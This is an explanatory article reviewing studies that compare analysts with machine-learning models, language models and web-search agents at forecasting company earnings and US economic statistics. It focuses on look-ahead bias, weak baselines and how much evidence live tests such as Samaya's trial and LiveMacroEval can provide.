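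Investors also know that companies usually beat the consensus forecast. *Companies Beat Earnings 75.9% of the Time* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes a study by Daniel Rabetti, Jiaqi Shao and Che Zhang that compared analysts with a prediction market. Companies beat the consensus 76% of the time, while the analysts' forecasts implied they would do so only 44% of the time. For companies with long runs of beats, the market became more accurate and the analysts became less accurate. The study covers a short period, but it suggests that prediction-market prices could be a tougher baseline than the consensus.

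### A random forest that seemed to beat the analysts

van Binsbergen and colleagues wanted a forecast free of the analysts' errors, and they trained a random forest to produce one. Each of its 2,000 decision trees splits companies into groups according to their characteristics and forecasts the average earnings of the group. In the example that the paper gives, the first split is on past earnings. Companies below the threshold get a forecast of 6 cents and the others 73 cents, and further splits then refine both figures.

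The random forest's inputs were past earnings, the share price, 67 financial ratios, four economic series and the analysts' own forecasts. Each month, the researchers trained the forest on the most recent year of data (two years for the longest horizon) and forecast earnings from one quarter to two years ahead. They used the economic figures available at the time, not later revisions. The analysts' forecasts were the most important input, so the forest's output was more a correction of those forecasts than an independent alternative to them.

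The random forest's published errors are smaller than the analysts' at every horizon. The last column below shows the result of a much simpler correction, which subtracts the analysts' average error over the whole period from each of their forecasts.

| Horizon | Analysts' average excess over results | Mean squared error: analysts | Mean squared error: random forest | Skill score of the forest against analysts | Skill score of subtracting the average excess |
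|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 6% | 1% |
| Two quarters | $0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 8% | 3% |
| Three quarters | $0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 8% | 4% |
| One year | $0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 2% | 3% |
| Two years | $0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 | 6% | 7% |

For annual earnings, subtracting a single constant from the analysts' forecasts would have been slightly more accurate than using a random forest of 2,000 trees. Nobody could have known the exact constant in advance, but a forecaster could have estimated it from earlier years. The forest did add some accuracy to the quarterly forecasts, if its reported errors are correct.

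For each company, van Binsbergen and colleagues subtracted the random forest's earnings forecast from the analysts' forecast and divided the difference by the share price. Every month they sorted companies into five groups by this measure. The group with the least optimistic analysts returned 1.32% a month, while the group with the most optimistic analysts lost 0.14%. Buying the first group and shorting the second produced a monthly alpha of 1.54% after adjusting for five standard factors, or roughly 18% a year, with a *t*-statistic of 5.84.

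In *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025) attribute this profit to look-ahead bias. The alpha disappeared when they removed the bias. They also found that linear models forecast as accurately and earned more from trading, and that no other machine-learning model or combination of models restored the predictability. Van Binsbergen and colleagues submitted a corrigendum to their paper in January 2025, which is listed in the references of *Expectations Matter*, a paper on when to use machine-learning earnings forecasts.

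Zhang and colleagues' result contradicts one of the original paper's main conclusions. Van Binsbergen and colleagues had argued that linear models were less accurate than the analysts and that profits from trading on them vanished after the 2000s, while the forest's lasted. If linear models are as good as the forest, the forest's results don't depend on its ability to find interactions between inputs. Zhang and colleagues compare kinds of model, so their work doesn't by itself settle whether either kind still beats the analysts at the shorter horizons.

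The original paper described its forecasts as out-of-sample by design, and its *t*-statistic was high enough to survive almost any correction for the number of strategies tried. Both features would have reassured most readers, but neither rules out a leak. A high *t*-statistic only makes luck an unlikely explanation, and profits from a leak don't come from luck. The size of the result was a warning sign. An alpha of 18% a year over 34 years, from mostly public data, is large enough to justify rebuilding the data from scratch before believing it.

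### Language models that read the filings

A random forest takes numbers, but language models can also read text, including much of what managers say about the coming quarter. Several research groups have therefore compared language models with analysts. *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, compared GPT-4 with analysts using standardised financial statements. The main objection to such a test is that the model's training data may include the companies' later results, which it could draw on even when the names are hidden.

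A larger test, *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, October 2026), used 45,964 quarterly reports that US companies filed with the SEC between 2001 and 2024. It is separate from Wang's trading benchmark. The test gave 13 open models the section in which managers discuss the results, typically about 6,500 words long, along with the company's rank among others on measures such as revenue growth and debt, and a summary of the analysts' forecasts. Each model then forecast the next quarter's earnings per share under standard accounting rules, which count one-off items such as Robinhood's 7-cent loss on investments.

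The strongest models had a smaller error than the median analyst for about 40–43% of reports. This is a weak result, because an analyst of ordinary ability would beat the median analyst about half the time, and the consensus is usually more accurate than the median analyst. The models also had more recent information, because the analysts made their forecasts before the company filed the report that the models read. Any memory of past earnings would have helped the models too, since most of the test period falls before their training ended.

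The strongest models beat the most accurate analyst on 22–25% of reports. How good that is depends on how many analysts follow each company. A forecaster of equal ability would have the smallest error about 9% of the time when added to a group of ten analysts, and 25% of the time when added to a group of three. The measure also favors extreme forecasts. A forecast just above the highest analyst's beats all the analysts whenever reported earnings are higher still, and loses to most of them otherwise. On average, the models put 59% of their forecasts outside the analysts' range.

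Wang and colleagues then asked each model to adjust the consensus by up to $3 a share in either direction, instead of giving a forecast directly. The models saw the consensus in both versions, so the experiment tested the effect of starting from it. With adjustments, 59.5% of forecasts fell inside the analysts' range, up from 41.1%. The models beat the median analyst about as often as before (1.2 percentage points more, *p* = 0.54) but beat the best analyst 7.4 points less often. Only one of the 13 models, Llama-Fin-8B, beat the median analyst more than half the time (52.5%).

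The mean absolute error also rose, by 10.8, but a few extreme records, for example from companies that had split their shares, could dominate that average. If the models kept to the $3 limit, an average increase of $10.80 a share would mean that the consensus itself missed by at least $7.80 on average, and few companies earn that much in a quarter. The win rates are less sensitive to extreme records, and they suggest that starting from the consensus made the models sound more like analysts without making them more accurate.

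The same models did somewhat better at ranking companies by how their share prices would respond to the filing. On the filing day, the best average rank correlation between a model's scores and the returns was 0.077. Some of that day's price change may come before the filing is public, so the next day is a fairer test. With company names and dates hidden, one of the largest models, Qwen3-32B, had a next-day correlation of 0.028. The headline scores in Wang's trading benchmark had a similar correlation, and even low trading costs eliminated their profit. Adding the analysts' expectations did not improve the average ranking.

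All 13 models have between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may not carry over to those. A small experiment shows how much even small models can differ. Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, wrote artificial earnings announcements and asked six open models whether the share would do well. Changing the result from a miss to a beat moved the answer of Qwen2.5-7B, the largest, by 87 percentage points. The other five moved by less than 7 points and responded more to the past month's share price. They also gave the tone of the commentary more than twice the weight of the earnings surprise, even though the text said the commentary contained no new facts. These five were also poor at recognising a beat when asked directly, so some of them may not have been able to interpret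 the numbers at all.

### Forty wins out of fifty

The most favourable result for an automated analyst comes from a live test of Samaya, a start-up that sells AI tools to banks and hedge funds. Samaya had told *Fortune* that it could predict earnings better than analysts, and *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes the test that followed. *Fortune* and Samaya selected 50 companies from ten sectors that would report between 26 October and 5 November 2026. Samaya forecast either earnings per share or revenue for each company at least a day before its report, and *Fortune* recorded the forecast beside the Bloomberg consensus. Samaya's forecast was closer to the reported figure for 40 of the 50 companies.

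The test was live, so no outcomes could leak into it, and a journalist held the spreadsheet, so Samaya couldn't drop its failures. This makes it more trustworthy than most backtests in this field. The remaining doubts are about what a score of 40 means.

If each comparison were a fair coin flip, the probability of at least *k* wins in *n* comparisons would be

P = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

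where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* wins from *n*, and *p* is the chance of winning each one. With *n* = 50, *k* = 40 and *p* = 0.5, the answer is about 1 in 84,000. Luck of that kind can't explain Samaya's result.

A coin flip is the wrong baseline because the consensus is usually too low. A rule that adds a very small amount to every consensus forecast is closer to actual earnings whenever the company beats the consensus by more than half that amount. The rule is therefore more accurate than the consensus about as often as companies beat it.

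| Share of companies that beat the consensus | Probability that the rule wins 40 or more of 50 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001% |
| 75% | 26% |
| 78% (five-year average for earnings) | 44% |
| 84% (third quarter of 2026, earnings) | 83% |

Samaya forecast revenue for some companies, and revenue beats are less common than earnings beats. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026) reports that 66% of the companies that had reported by 23 October beat the revenue consensus. If half of Samaya's 50 targets were revenue and half were earnings, the average chance of a beat would have been about 75%, and the rule would have had roughly a one-in-four chance of matching Samaya's score.

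In one of the article's examples, Samaya correctly forecast that Verizon's revenue would be lower than analysts expected, so it was not simply adding a little to each consensus. The table compares five of its forecasts with a rule that adds 2% to the consensus.

| Target | Reported | Consensus | Samaya | Consensus plus 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.31bn | $34.77bn | $34.52bn | $35.47bn |
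| UPS, adjusted earnings per share | $1.67 | $1.62 | $1.65 | $1.65 |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.31bn | $2.18bn | $2.30bn | $2.22bn |
| Permian Resources, earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.625 | $0.69 | $0.64 |
| Yum Brands, earnings per share | $1.56 | $1.49 | $1.42 | $1.52 |

Samaya and the 2% rule each beat the consensus for four of the five companies. With errors measured as a percentage of the reported figure, Samaya's skill score against the consensus is 45% and the rule's is 40%. Almost all of Samaya's squared error comes from Yum Brands, where it moved away from the consensus in the wrong direction. But its forecasts for Palantir and Permian Resources were much better than the rule's, and a habit of forecasting above the consensus can't explain that precision. Roberts chose these companies because they were notable, and the 2% was chosen with hindsight, so neither score is strong evidence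 about the other 45 companies.

Samaya helped choose the list of 50 and could have favoured sectors where it knew its system worked well. The Bloomberg consensus could also be older than Samaya's forecasts, which would give Samaya an advantage. All 50 results come from the same two weeks of one earnings season, so they may not be independent. If the correlation between them were only 0.05, they would carry as much information as about 15 independent results. Samaya's score would then be 2.3 standard errors above a coin flip instead of 4.2, and less than half a standard error above the 75% rule.

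Samaya's chief executive, Maithra Raghu, told Roberts that most of its losses were at very big companies, which are the subject of a lot of private bank research. Samaya's system learned from public material such as filings, news and interview transcripts. Its losses included Amazon and Google, which fits this explanation, although ten losses are too few to establish a pattern. Raghu may add analysts' notes to the training data but worries that the system would learn their habit of staying close to the consensus. The experiment with SEC filings gives that worry some support, because the models that had to start from the consensus moved closer to the analysts' forecasts and became no more accurate.

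### A trial that would settle it

*Fortune*'s spreadsheet could already be used to check how Samaya did when it forecast less than the consensus. A tendency to forecast above the consensus can't produce wins in those cases. Suppose Samaya went below the consensus for 12 companies and 8 of them missed it. If a quarter of all companies miss, someone who picked 12 at random would do that well about once in 360 attempts. Eight correct warnings out of 12 would therefore be better evidence of skill than 40 wins out of 50.

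A full trial would cover every company in the S&P 500 and a set of smaller ones, so that nobody could hand-pick the companies. The forecaster would predict earnings and revenue for each company, using an accounting measure fixed beforehand, and submit the forecasts to a third party the day before each report. The organisers would record the analysts' consensus at the same time.

The test should use other baselines besides the analyst consensus. A better one adds each company's usual earnings surprise, such as the average of its past eight, to the current consensus. For smaller companies, where Bradshaw and colleagues found that analysts could be less accurate than a random walk, the test also needs the earnings figure from the same quarter a year earlier. Where a prediction market offers contracts on a company's earnings, their price is also worth recording.

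Counting wins is a slow way to distinguish a good forecaster from the adjusted consensus. Telling an 80% win rate from a 75% one at a *t*-statistic of 2 takes about 300 independent results, and one season doesn't contain that many because companies' surprises move together. The sizes of the errors carry more information, so the organisers could divide each error by the typical size of that company's past surprises, which keeps a few volatile companies from dominating, and run the Diebold–Mariano test on the season averages. Eight seasons (two years) would give a reasonable first answer if the forecaster's lead were large and steady.

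A quicker test is to predict whether each company's earnings surprise will be above or below its sector's median. Adding the same percentage to every consensus forecast gives no advantage in this test, because it raises all the forecasts together. One or two earnings seasons of the S&P 500 could provide the 400 nearly independent results needed to distinguish a 55% hit rate from chance, as long as the model doesn't change during that time.

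An investor would also need to compare the forecaster's departures from the consensus with the share price moves on the day of each report. The price may already include the surprise, as it did at Norwick Pumps.

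## Testing inflation, growth and jobs forecasts

Companies report hundreds of results each earnings season, but the US government publishes only one consumer price figure a month and one first estimate of GDP a quarter. A test of economic forecasts therefore has to use either decades of past data, which risks look-ahead bias, or a small number of live releases.

How far ahead the forecast looks also matters. Inflation usually means the rise in prices over twelve months. Someone who nowcasts May's rate in early June already knows the price changes for eleven of those months, while someone who forecasts it a year earlier knows none of them. A program can therefore be good at nowcasting inflation and useless at forecasting it a year ahead.

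### Forecasting months ahead with hundreds of inputs

Atkeson and Ohanian found that nothing they tried forecast inflation better than the past year's rate. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues got a better result with machine learning and far more data in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (2021). In the 2019 working-paper version, they forecast monthly consumer price inflation up to a year ahead, for every month from 1990 to 2015. Their 508 inputs were four months of history for 122 US economic series and for four summaries of those series, plus past inflation.

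A random forest was the most accurate method at most horizons. It beat the random walk, an autoregression and a model that splits inflation into a slow trend and noise. Medeiros and colleagues repeated the test for 2001–2015 using the data as published at the time, and machine learning was still more accurate. The advantage seemed to come partly from the choice of inputs and partly from interactions between them. A linear model that used the random forest's chosen variables did worse than the forest at all but the shortest horizon.

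The random forest's root mean squared error was almost 30% lower than the random walk's, but this is less impressive than it looks. The random walk is a weak baseline for monthly inflation because it repeats whatever was unusual about last month. If inflation were pure noise around a fixed average, forecasting that average would have an error 29% lower than the random walk's. Real inflation is more persistent, so forecasting the average would beat the random walk by less. The random forest also beat the autoregression and the trend model, which is better evidence of its skill because both already smooth out the noise.

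The sample also ends before the pandemic. *LGB+* (Goulet Coulombe, 2026) tests several methods on data from before and after it. The paper's own method, also called LGB+, is a form of boosting, which builds a forecast from many small corrections, each fitted to the remaining errors. Standard boosting uses a small decision tree for every correction, but a tree needs many splits to approximate a straight line, and there are only about 250 quarters of data. At each step, LGB+ therefore fits both a tree and a straight-line relation with one input, tests them on quarters left out of the fitting, and keeps the better one.

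The table shows each method's root mean squared error divided by that of an autoregression, so a figure below 1 means the method was more accurate. The professionals are the panel in the quarterly US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The later period starts in 2021 for inflation and 2022 for the other two, and ends in early 2025.

| Target | 2007–2019: random forest | 2007–2019: LGB+ | 2007–2019: professionals | After the pandemic: random forest | After the pandemic: LGB+ | After the pandemic: professionals |
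|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, next quarter | 0.86 | 0.67 | 1.07 | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| Unemployment, a year ahead | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| GDP growth, next quarter | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| GDP growth, a year ahead | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Inflation, next quarter | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| Inflation, a year ahead | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 1.18 | 1.00 |

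Before the pandemic, LGB+ had a skill score of 55% for next quarter's unemployment. Its most useful input by far was past unemployment. New claims for unemployment benefits also helped, because they feed almost mechanically into the unemployment rate. After the pandemic, its forecasts of next quarter's unemployment were much worse than the autoregression's. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and several inputs that had fallen before earlier recessions fell again, but no recession followed. For output and jobs, only the professional forecasters avoided predicting a recession.

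Goulet Coulombe's full comparison also covers industrial production, housing starts and the gap between long and short interest rates. With three horizons for each variable, that makes 18 tests in each period. LGB+ beat the autoregression in eight tests before the pandemic and eight after it, but only one of those wins was on the same test. The most consistent of the seven machine-learning methods beat the autoregression in both periods in five tests. The later period has only 13 to 17 quarters, so chance explains some of the change. Still, someone who chose a method in 2019 on its past record would mostly have chosen wrongly.

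The professionals' inflation forecasts were the best in the table before the pandemic, but after it their next-quarter forecasts were the worst. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, examined that failure with a neural network that estimates the lasting part of inflation from 122 economic series. He refitted it every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. In early 2021, the professionals expected 2.2% inflation over the next year, his model forecast close to 4%, and the outcome was 7.3%. But the professionals anticipated the later fall in inflation sooner, and over the whole episode a simple autoregression was about as accurate as the neural network. Montes-Galdón also designed the model knowing that inflation had surged, an advantage that monthly refitting can't remove.

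### Pretrained time-series models

The methods above learn from the economic data they forecast. A time-series foundation model instead learns from a large collection of many kinds of series, such as web traffic and electricity use, and can then forecast a series it was never fitted to. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM are well-known examples. They work on numbers rather than text, but they can have the same memory problem as language models, because their training data may include the values they are asked to forecast.

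*MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) builds a model that cannot have memorised the outcomes it is tested on. It first trains the model on about ten million artificial series, which contain no real economic history. Then, for each month in the test, it takes the US data exactly as published at that time and creates more training data from it, by simulating from standard econometric models fitted to the data and by reshuffling blocks of the data itself. Updating the model in this way took nine minutes a month, which is practical only because the model has about one million parameters, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2.

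The researchers tested it on FRED-MD, a database of about 126 monthly US series. It beat a one-lag autoregression in roughly 80% of the combinations of series and forecast horizon, and in 86% of those one month ahead. It also beat Chronos-2 in most direct comparisons, despite being a hundredth of the size and having no memory of the outcomes, so Chronos-2 probably didn't gain much from any such memory. The 80% figure counts wins regardless of size, so some margins may be very small, and a one-lag autoregression is an easy baseline to beat. Many of the series also move together, so the wins are far from independent.

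Carriero and colleagues cite a separate comparison in which Chronos-2 beat a Bayesian vector autoregression, a standard econometric model of many series at once, by the largest margin during crises. A flexible model may well cope better with sudden breaks, but a model that had memorised the outcomes would show the same pattern, since knowing the outcome helps most in a crisis.

A newer paper, *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), tested forecasts on data from after the models' training. Each method received 240 months of history up to December 2024 for 101 FRED-MD series and forecast the next 18 months. TimesFM-3, Google's latest version, had trained on data up to November 2023. AutoARIMA, a program that automatically picks a simple statistical model for each series, was the most accurate method. It was also the most accurate from November 2025 onward, when its average error was 0.72 times that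 of a naive forecast on earlier data. TimesFM-3's was 0.86, and it beat only the naive methods.

Much of TimesFM-3's shortfall came from a few series. For example, it extended the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates far beyond what happened. All 101 forecasts started from the same month, so the test covers one stretch of economic history, and a different starting month could change the ranking. The two papers don't really conflict, because a one-lag autoregression is easier to beat than AutoARIMA. Anyone considering a foundation model for economic data should require it to beat AutoARIMA on the same series, since AutoARIMA takes very little compute to run.

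### Language models that forecast the past

In an early test, Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici (2024) asked Google's PaLM to forecast past US inflation, and its mean squared error was lower than that of the Survey of Professional Forecasters overall, in most years and at almost all horizons. But Garavito-Acosta and colleagues, who summarise the study, describe these forecasts as in-sample, meaning that the model's training covered the period, an advantage the professionals did not have. GPT-4 Turbo came much closer to the Cleveland Fed's accuracy on months in its training data than on later ones, so PaLM's lead is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

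Other researchers had language models simulate individual forecasters. The simulated members of the Survey of Professional Forecasters that Hansen and co-authors built often outperformed the human experts, according to *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026). Here too, the model may already have seen the outcomes if the surveys date from its training period. Iadisernia and Camassa did something similar with GPT-4o and the European Central Bank's survey, and the model's forecasts were about as accurate as the panel's. Leaving out the detailed descriptions of each economist made no measurable difference.

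The simulated economists also agreed with each other far more than the real ones did. This removes most of the benefit of a panel, since averaging forecasts helps only when their errors differ. If 100 simulated forecasters have errors with a correlation of 0.9, their average is about as accurate as the average of 1.1 independent forecasts. The spread of forecasts in a survey is also a rough guide to how uncertain the outlook is, which a panel that nearly always agrees can't provide.

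More recent retrospective tests give mixed results. In a study by Giannellis and co-authors (2026), GPT-5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally forecast US and euro-area inflation one month ahead better than the random walk and an autoregression. In Argentina, GPT-4o Mini matched the central bank's survey when monthly inflation was moderate, but underestimated the sharpest increases.

Garavito-Acosta and colleagues avoid the leak by collecting live forecasts of Colombian inflation. Each day, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast the next 24 months, first with little information and then with more data, economic guidance and web search. With more information, the forecasts stayed above the central bank's 3% target and looked more like those in surveys, which makes them more plausible but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers have not scored the forecasts because there are too few outcomes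 so far. A 24-month forecast made in August 2026 cannot be scored until the second half of 2028.

### LiveMacroEval's hourly nowcasts

Nowcasts have outcomes within weeks, so researchers can test them live much sooner. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* introduces LiveMacroEval, the most thorough live test so far. It covers 16 US statistics:

| Group | Statistics |
|---|---|
| Supply and production | GDP, industrial production, durable goods orders, a survey of manufacturers |
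| Demand and inflation | Consumer prices (CPI), producer prices, the Federal Reserve's preferred price index (PCE), real consumer spending, retail sales, a survey of service firms |
| Labor market | Payrolls, the unemployment rate |
| Housing | Building permits, housing starts, new home sales, existing home sales |

The researchers ran four agents with web search, based on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Every hour, from the last week of the month being measured until the official release, each agent searched for news and estimated each statistic. The releases came out between December 2025 and early May 2026. To check the search tool, the researchers kept GPT-5 running for five days after three of the releases, and its nowcasts jumped to the official figure within a day. The errors before a release therefore probably did not come from failing to find published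 numbers.

The main baseline was the Bloomberg consensus, the median of about 50 to 80 economists' forecasts, which Bloomberg updates until the release. The others were nowcasts of GDP, CPI and unemployment from five regional Federal Reserve banks, and an automatic ARIMA model. The ARIMA model was at a disadvantage because it made one forecast at the start of each window and never updated it.

#### A score based on the stock market

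The researchers needed one number for 16 statistics in different units. Adding up squared errors would not work, because more than 99.99% of the total would come from payrolls and the four housing series, which are measured in thousands. They decided to weight each statistic by how much it moves share prices:

1. For each release from January 2010 to October 2025, they took the surprise, meaning the official figure minus the consensus, and divided it by the typical size of that statistic's surprises.
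2. They measured the change in S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it.
3. A regression then gave each statistic a weight β, the average price change that goes with a surprise of typical size. For CPI it is −0.11%, and for existing home sales only +0.005%.
4. In the live test, they took the agent's last nowcast before each release, worked out the surprise it implied, and multiplied that by β to get a predicted price change.
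5. They compared the squared errors of these predictions with those of the consensus. The consensus implies no surprise, so its predicted change is always zero.

The LiveMacro Score is

(SS of consensus − SS of agent) / (SS of consensus + SS of agent)

where SS is the sum of squared errors in the predicted price changes. It runs from −1 to +1, and zero is a tie with the consensus.

Suppose the consensus for inflation is 2.7%, surprises are typically 0.1 points, and an agent's nowcast is 2.8%. The agent's implied surprise is +1, so its predicted price change is −0.11%. If inflation turns out to be 2.8% and futures fall by 0.20%, the squared error is about 0.008 for the agent and 0.040 for the consensus. The agent gets credit even though it predicted only about half of the fall.

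A perfect nowcast would still score well below 1, because share prices move for many other reasons, and that noise affects every agent's score. CPI and the manufacturing survey also carry 61% of the total weight. With weights this uneven, the 16 statistics are equivalent to about 4.7 equally weighted ones.

#### What the agents scored

The skill score and directional accuracy in the table are calculated on predicted price changes, and directional accuracy gives more weight to larger changes.

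| Forecaster | LiveMacro Score | Same result as a skill score | Directional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.004 | 0.8% | 57% |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 | 0% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | −6% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −6% | 43% |
| Automatic ARIMA | −0.118 | −27% | above 50% |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | −28% | 57% |

GPT-5 tied with the consensus, for a score of zero. The other three agents did worse than the consensus, though two of them clearly beat the ARIMA model and the smaller Qwen model matched ARIMA. An agent that copied the consensus would also have scored zero, so the researchers checked whether the agents did that. The final nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 of a normal surprise, and this gap did not close as the release approached. GPT-5's departures from the consensus therefore helped about as much as they hurt.

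The ranking depends on which nowcast is scored. When the researchers used each agent's median nowcast from the day before the release, Qwen3-235B came first at −0.007, GPT-5 fell to −0.017, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped to −0.132, below the ARIMA model. The main published confidence intervals allow for errors in the weights β but treat the releases as fixed, so they leave out the uncertainty from which surprises happened to occur in those five months.

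The researchers also simulated hourly $1 bets at prices from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on the range that a statistic will fall in. On GDP, three of the four agents earned more than the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast earned the most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the most on unemployment, where the Bloomberg consensus lost every bet. The thousands of bets depend on only five outcomes: one GDP release and two each for CPI and unemployment. For example, the New York Fed's nowcast led to 110 consecutive bets on the same GDP range at about 11 cents per dollar of payout, and they all won together when the figure came out.

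### Why institutions keep their lead on inflation

The agents' worst results were on prices and consumer spending. CPI, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of the average agent's shortfall against the consensus. The agents also did worse in Polymarket bets on CPI. Bets based on the Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 91% and those based on the Bloomberg consensus returned 44%, while the agents' returns ranged from 11% for Qwen3-80B to −72% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

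The consensus leaves very little room for improvement on inflation. It missed CPI by no more than 0.1 points in four of the five months, and it was exactly right about the PCE price index in four of five, so any different PCE forecast in those months would have been worse. Long-run inflation expectations in the US have been stable for two decades, and a nowcast of twelve-month inflation has to estimate only the latest monthly change, because the other eleven are already public.

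The remaining month is hard to forecast only when prices move suddenly, usually because of energy. In March 2026 gasoline prices rose 21.2%. Gasoline makes up about 2.9% of the CPI, so it accounted for roughly 0.6 points (0.029 × 21.2) of the 0.9% monthly rise. Anyone who tracked pump prices could have calculated most of this before the release. The Cleveland Fed's model does so automatically, using daily oil and weekly gasoline prices.

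The agents could search for the same prices but did not use them consistently. Inflation for March came out at 3.3%. Qwen3-80B stayed between 2.6% and 2.7%, close to the inflation rate excluding food and energy. Qwen3-235B reacted to the oil shock when it happened in early March, but raised its nowcast for February, which was already over. GPT-5 was at about 2.7% until 8 April, when reports on fuel stocks and the Federal Reserve's last meeting came out. Its nowcast jumped to about 3% that day and reached 3.3% just before the release. But it had also been unstable in the preceding days, and its bets on CPI lost 40% overall.

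GPT-5's written explanations also suggest why it is less steady than a fixed model. The researchers collected 7,078 of them from the summer of 2026. When GPT-5 showed a calculation, its arithmetic was right 93% of the time. But in about 70% of the cases where it gave both a calculation and a forecast, the two numbers differed, often because it had adjusted the result by judgment. In one example, it calculated a level of GDP from its growth forecast, then subtracted more than 1%, citing mixed signals. The explanations may not reflect how the model reached its number, and the researchers did not test whether the adjustments improved the forecasts.

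Agents also tended to miss sudden reversals. Retail sales rose 1.7% in March 2026. The consensus was 1.4%, while all four agents' final nowcasts were between 0.4% and 0.6%. The agents did better on statistics where the consensus is less accurate. In the February and March releases, every agent had a smaller error than the consensus on payrolls, and on producer prices by the time of the release. That is only two releases of each, but payrolls and producer prices are more promising than CPI for trying an agent.

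### A team that departed less from the consensus

The researchers later compared the original prompt with two more elaborate designs. They ran all three with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the releases from 9 July to 7 August 2026. The first new design added financial-analysis tools to the original prompt. The second was a team, in which one agent researched each number, another checked it independently, and a coordinating agent combined their estimates. A team run made 173 web searches on average and took about 15 minutes.

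Surprise sizes in the table are in units of each statistic's typical surprise. The real surprises averaged 0.62.

| Design | LiveMacro Score | Average predicted surprise | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.080 | 0.97 | 38% |
| With financial tools | −0.055 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Team of agents | +0.020 | 0.26 | 54% |
| GPT-5, single agent | −0.118 | 0.81 | 54% |
| Automatic ARIMA | −0.611 | 1.60 | 38% |

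Only the team beat the consensus. GPT-5 was right about the direction as often as the team but scored far lower, because its forecasts were three times as far from the consensus. GPT-5 had tied with the consensus in the earlier period, so its fall to −0.118 also shows how much a score can change between samples.

The researchers derived an exact version of the rule that a departure must not be too large for the forecaster's accuracy. Let κ be the size of the predicted price changes relative to the real ones, and φ the correlation between the two (calculated without subtracting their averages). Then

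score = (2κφ − κ²) / (2 + κ² − 2κφ)

which is above zero only if κ is positive and less than 2φ. For the team, κ was 0.10 and φ was 0.25. For the plain prompt, they were 0.34 and −0.08, so no amount of scaling down could have made its score positive.

The formula also shows how much of the team's gain came just from making smaller predictions. If the plain prompt's predictions had been scaled down to the size of the team's, its score would have risen from −0.080 to about −0.013, two thirds of the way to the team's +0.020. A user could get that part of the gain without the team by moving every nowcast most of the way towards the consensus. Combining two estimates that disagree has a similar effect, because the result falls between them.

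The last third depends on getting the direction right, and the evidence for that is weak. Each statistic comes out about once a month, so the test had about 16 releases, and the gap between 54% and 38% is only two or three of them. If all surprises were the same size, a 54% hit rate would justify departures of at most 0.10, much less than the team's 0.26. The team's score must therefore have depended on being right about the larger surprises or the statistics with the largest weights. The team's lead over the plain prompt was not statistically significant on the LiveMacro Score, but it was significant on a second score, which removes the market's noise by replacing the real price change with the one implied by the official figures.

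### How much a year of releases can show

Fifteen of the 16 statistics are monthly and GDP is quarterly, so a year contains 184 releases. Hourly nowcasts don't add to that number. In the first LiveMacroEval period, hundreds of thousands of nowcasts covered fewer than 80 releases. The weights reduce the information further, to the equivalent of roughly 55 equally weighted releases a year.

A skill score of 0.8%, like GPT-5's, corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 between predicted and actual price changes if the predictions are optimally scaled. The *t* statistic is about 0.09 × √*n* after *n* releases, so it takes around 500 releases, or nine years, to reach 2. At the team's correlation of 0.25, it would take only 64 releases, a little over a year. After one month live, the team's *t* was at most about 1. Running the same team for a year could show whether its lead is real, but the vendor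 would have to keep the model available throughout.

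## Deciding which work to give the agent and which to keep with people

GPT-5's economic nowcasts only tied with the Bloomberg consensus, but a forecaster that ties with professionals can still be worth using if it covers more companies, answers sooner or costs less. The usual case for automated analysis rests on these advantages and on a program having no client or bonus to protect. Some of these advantages hold up well, but others shrink as soon as competitors run the same program.

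### Coverage, speed, consistency and incentives

In the US sample used in *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025), analysts follow 22 companies on average. A program can process every listed company each night for the price of the computing. The extra coverage is most valuable for small and young companies, where human analysts are sometimes less accurate than a forecast that repeats last year's earnings. Shares in those companies cost more to trade, so the coverage may mainly benefit lenders or suppliers who need a forecast but won't trade on it.

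In Wang's data, the share prices of large US companies reflected a headline within about an hour, so a report that arrives the same evening instead of three days later is still too late to trade on the headline. The faster report does help a portfolio manager who wants new estimates for 40 holdings on the busiest day of earnings season.

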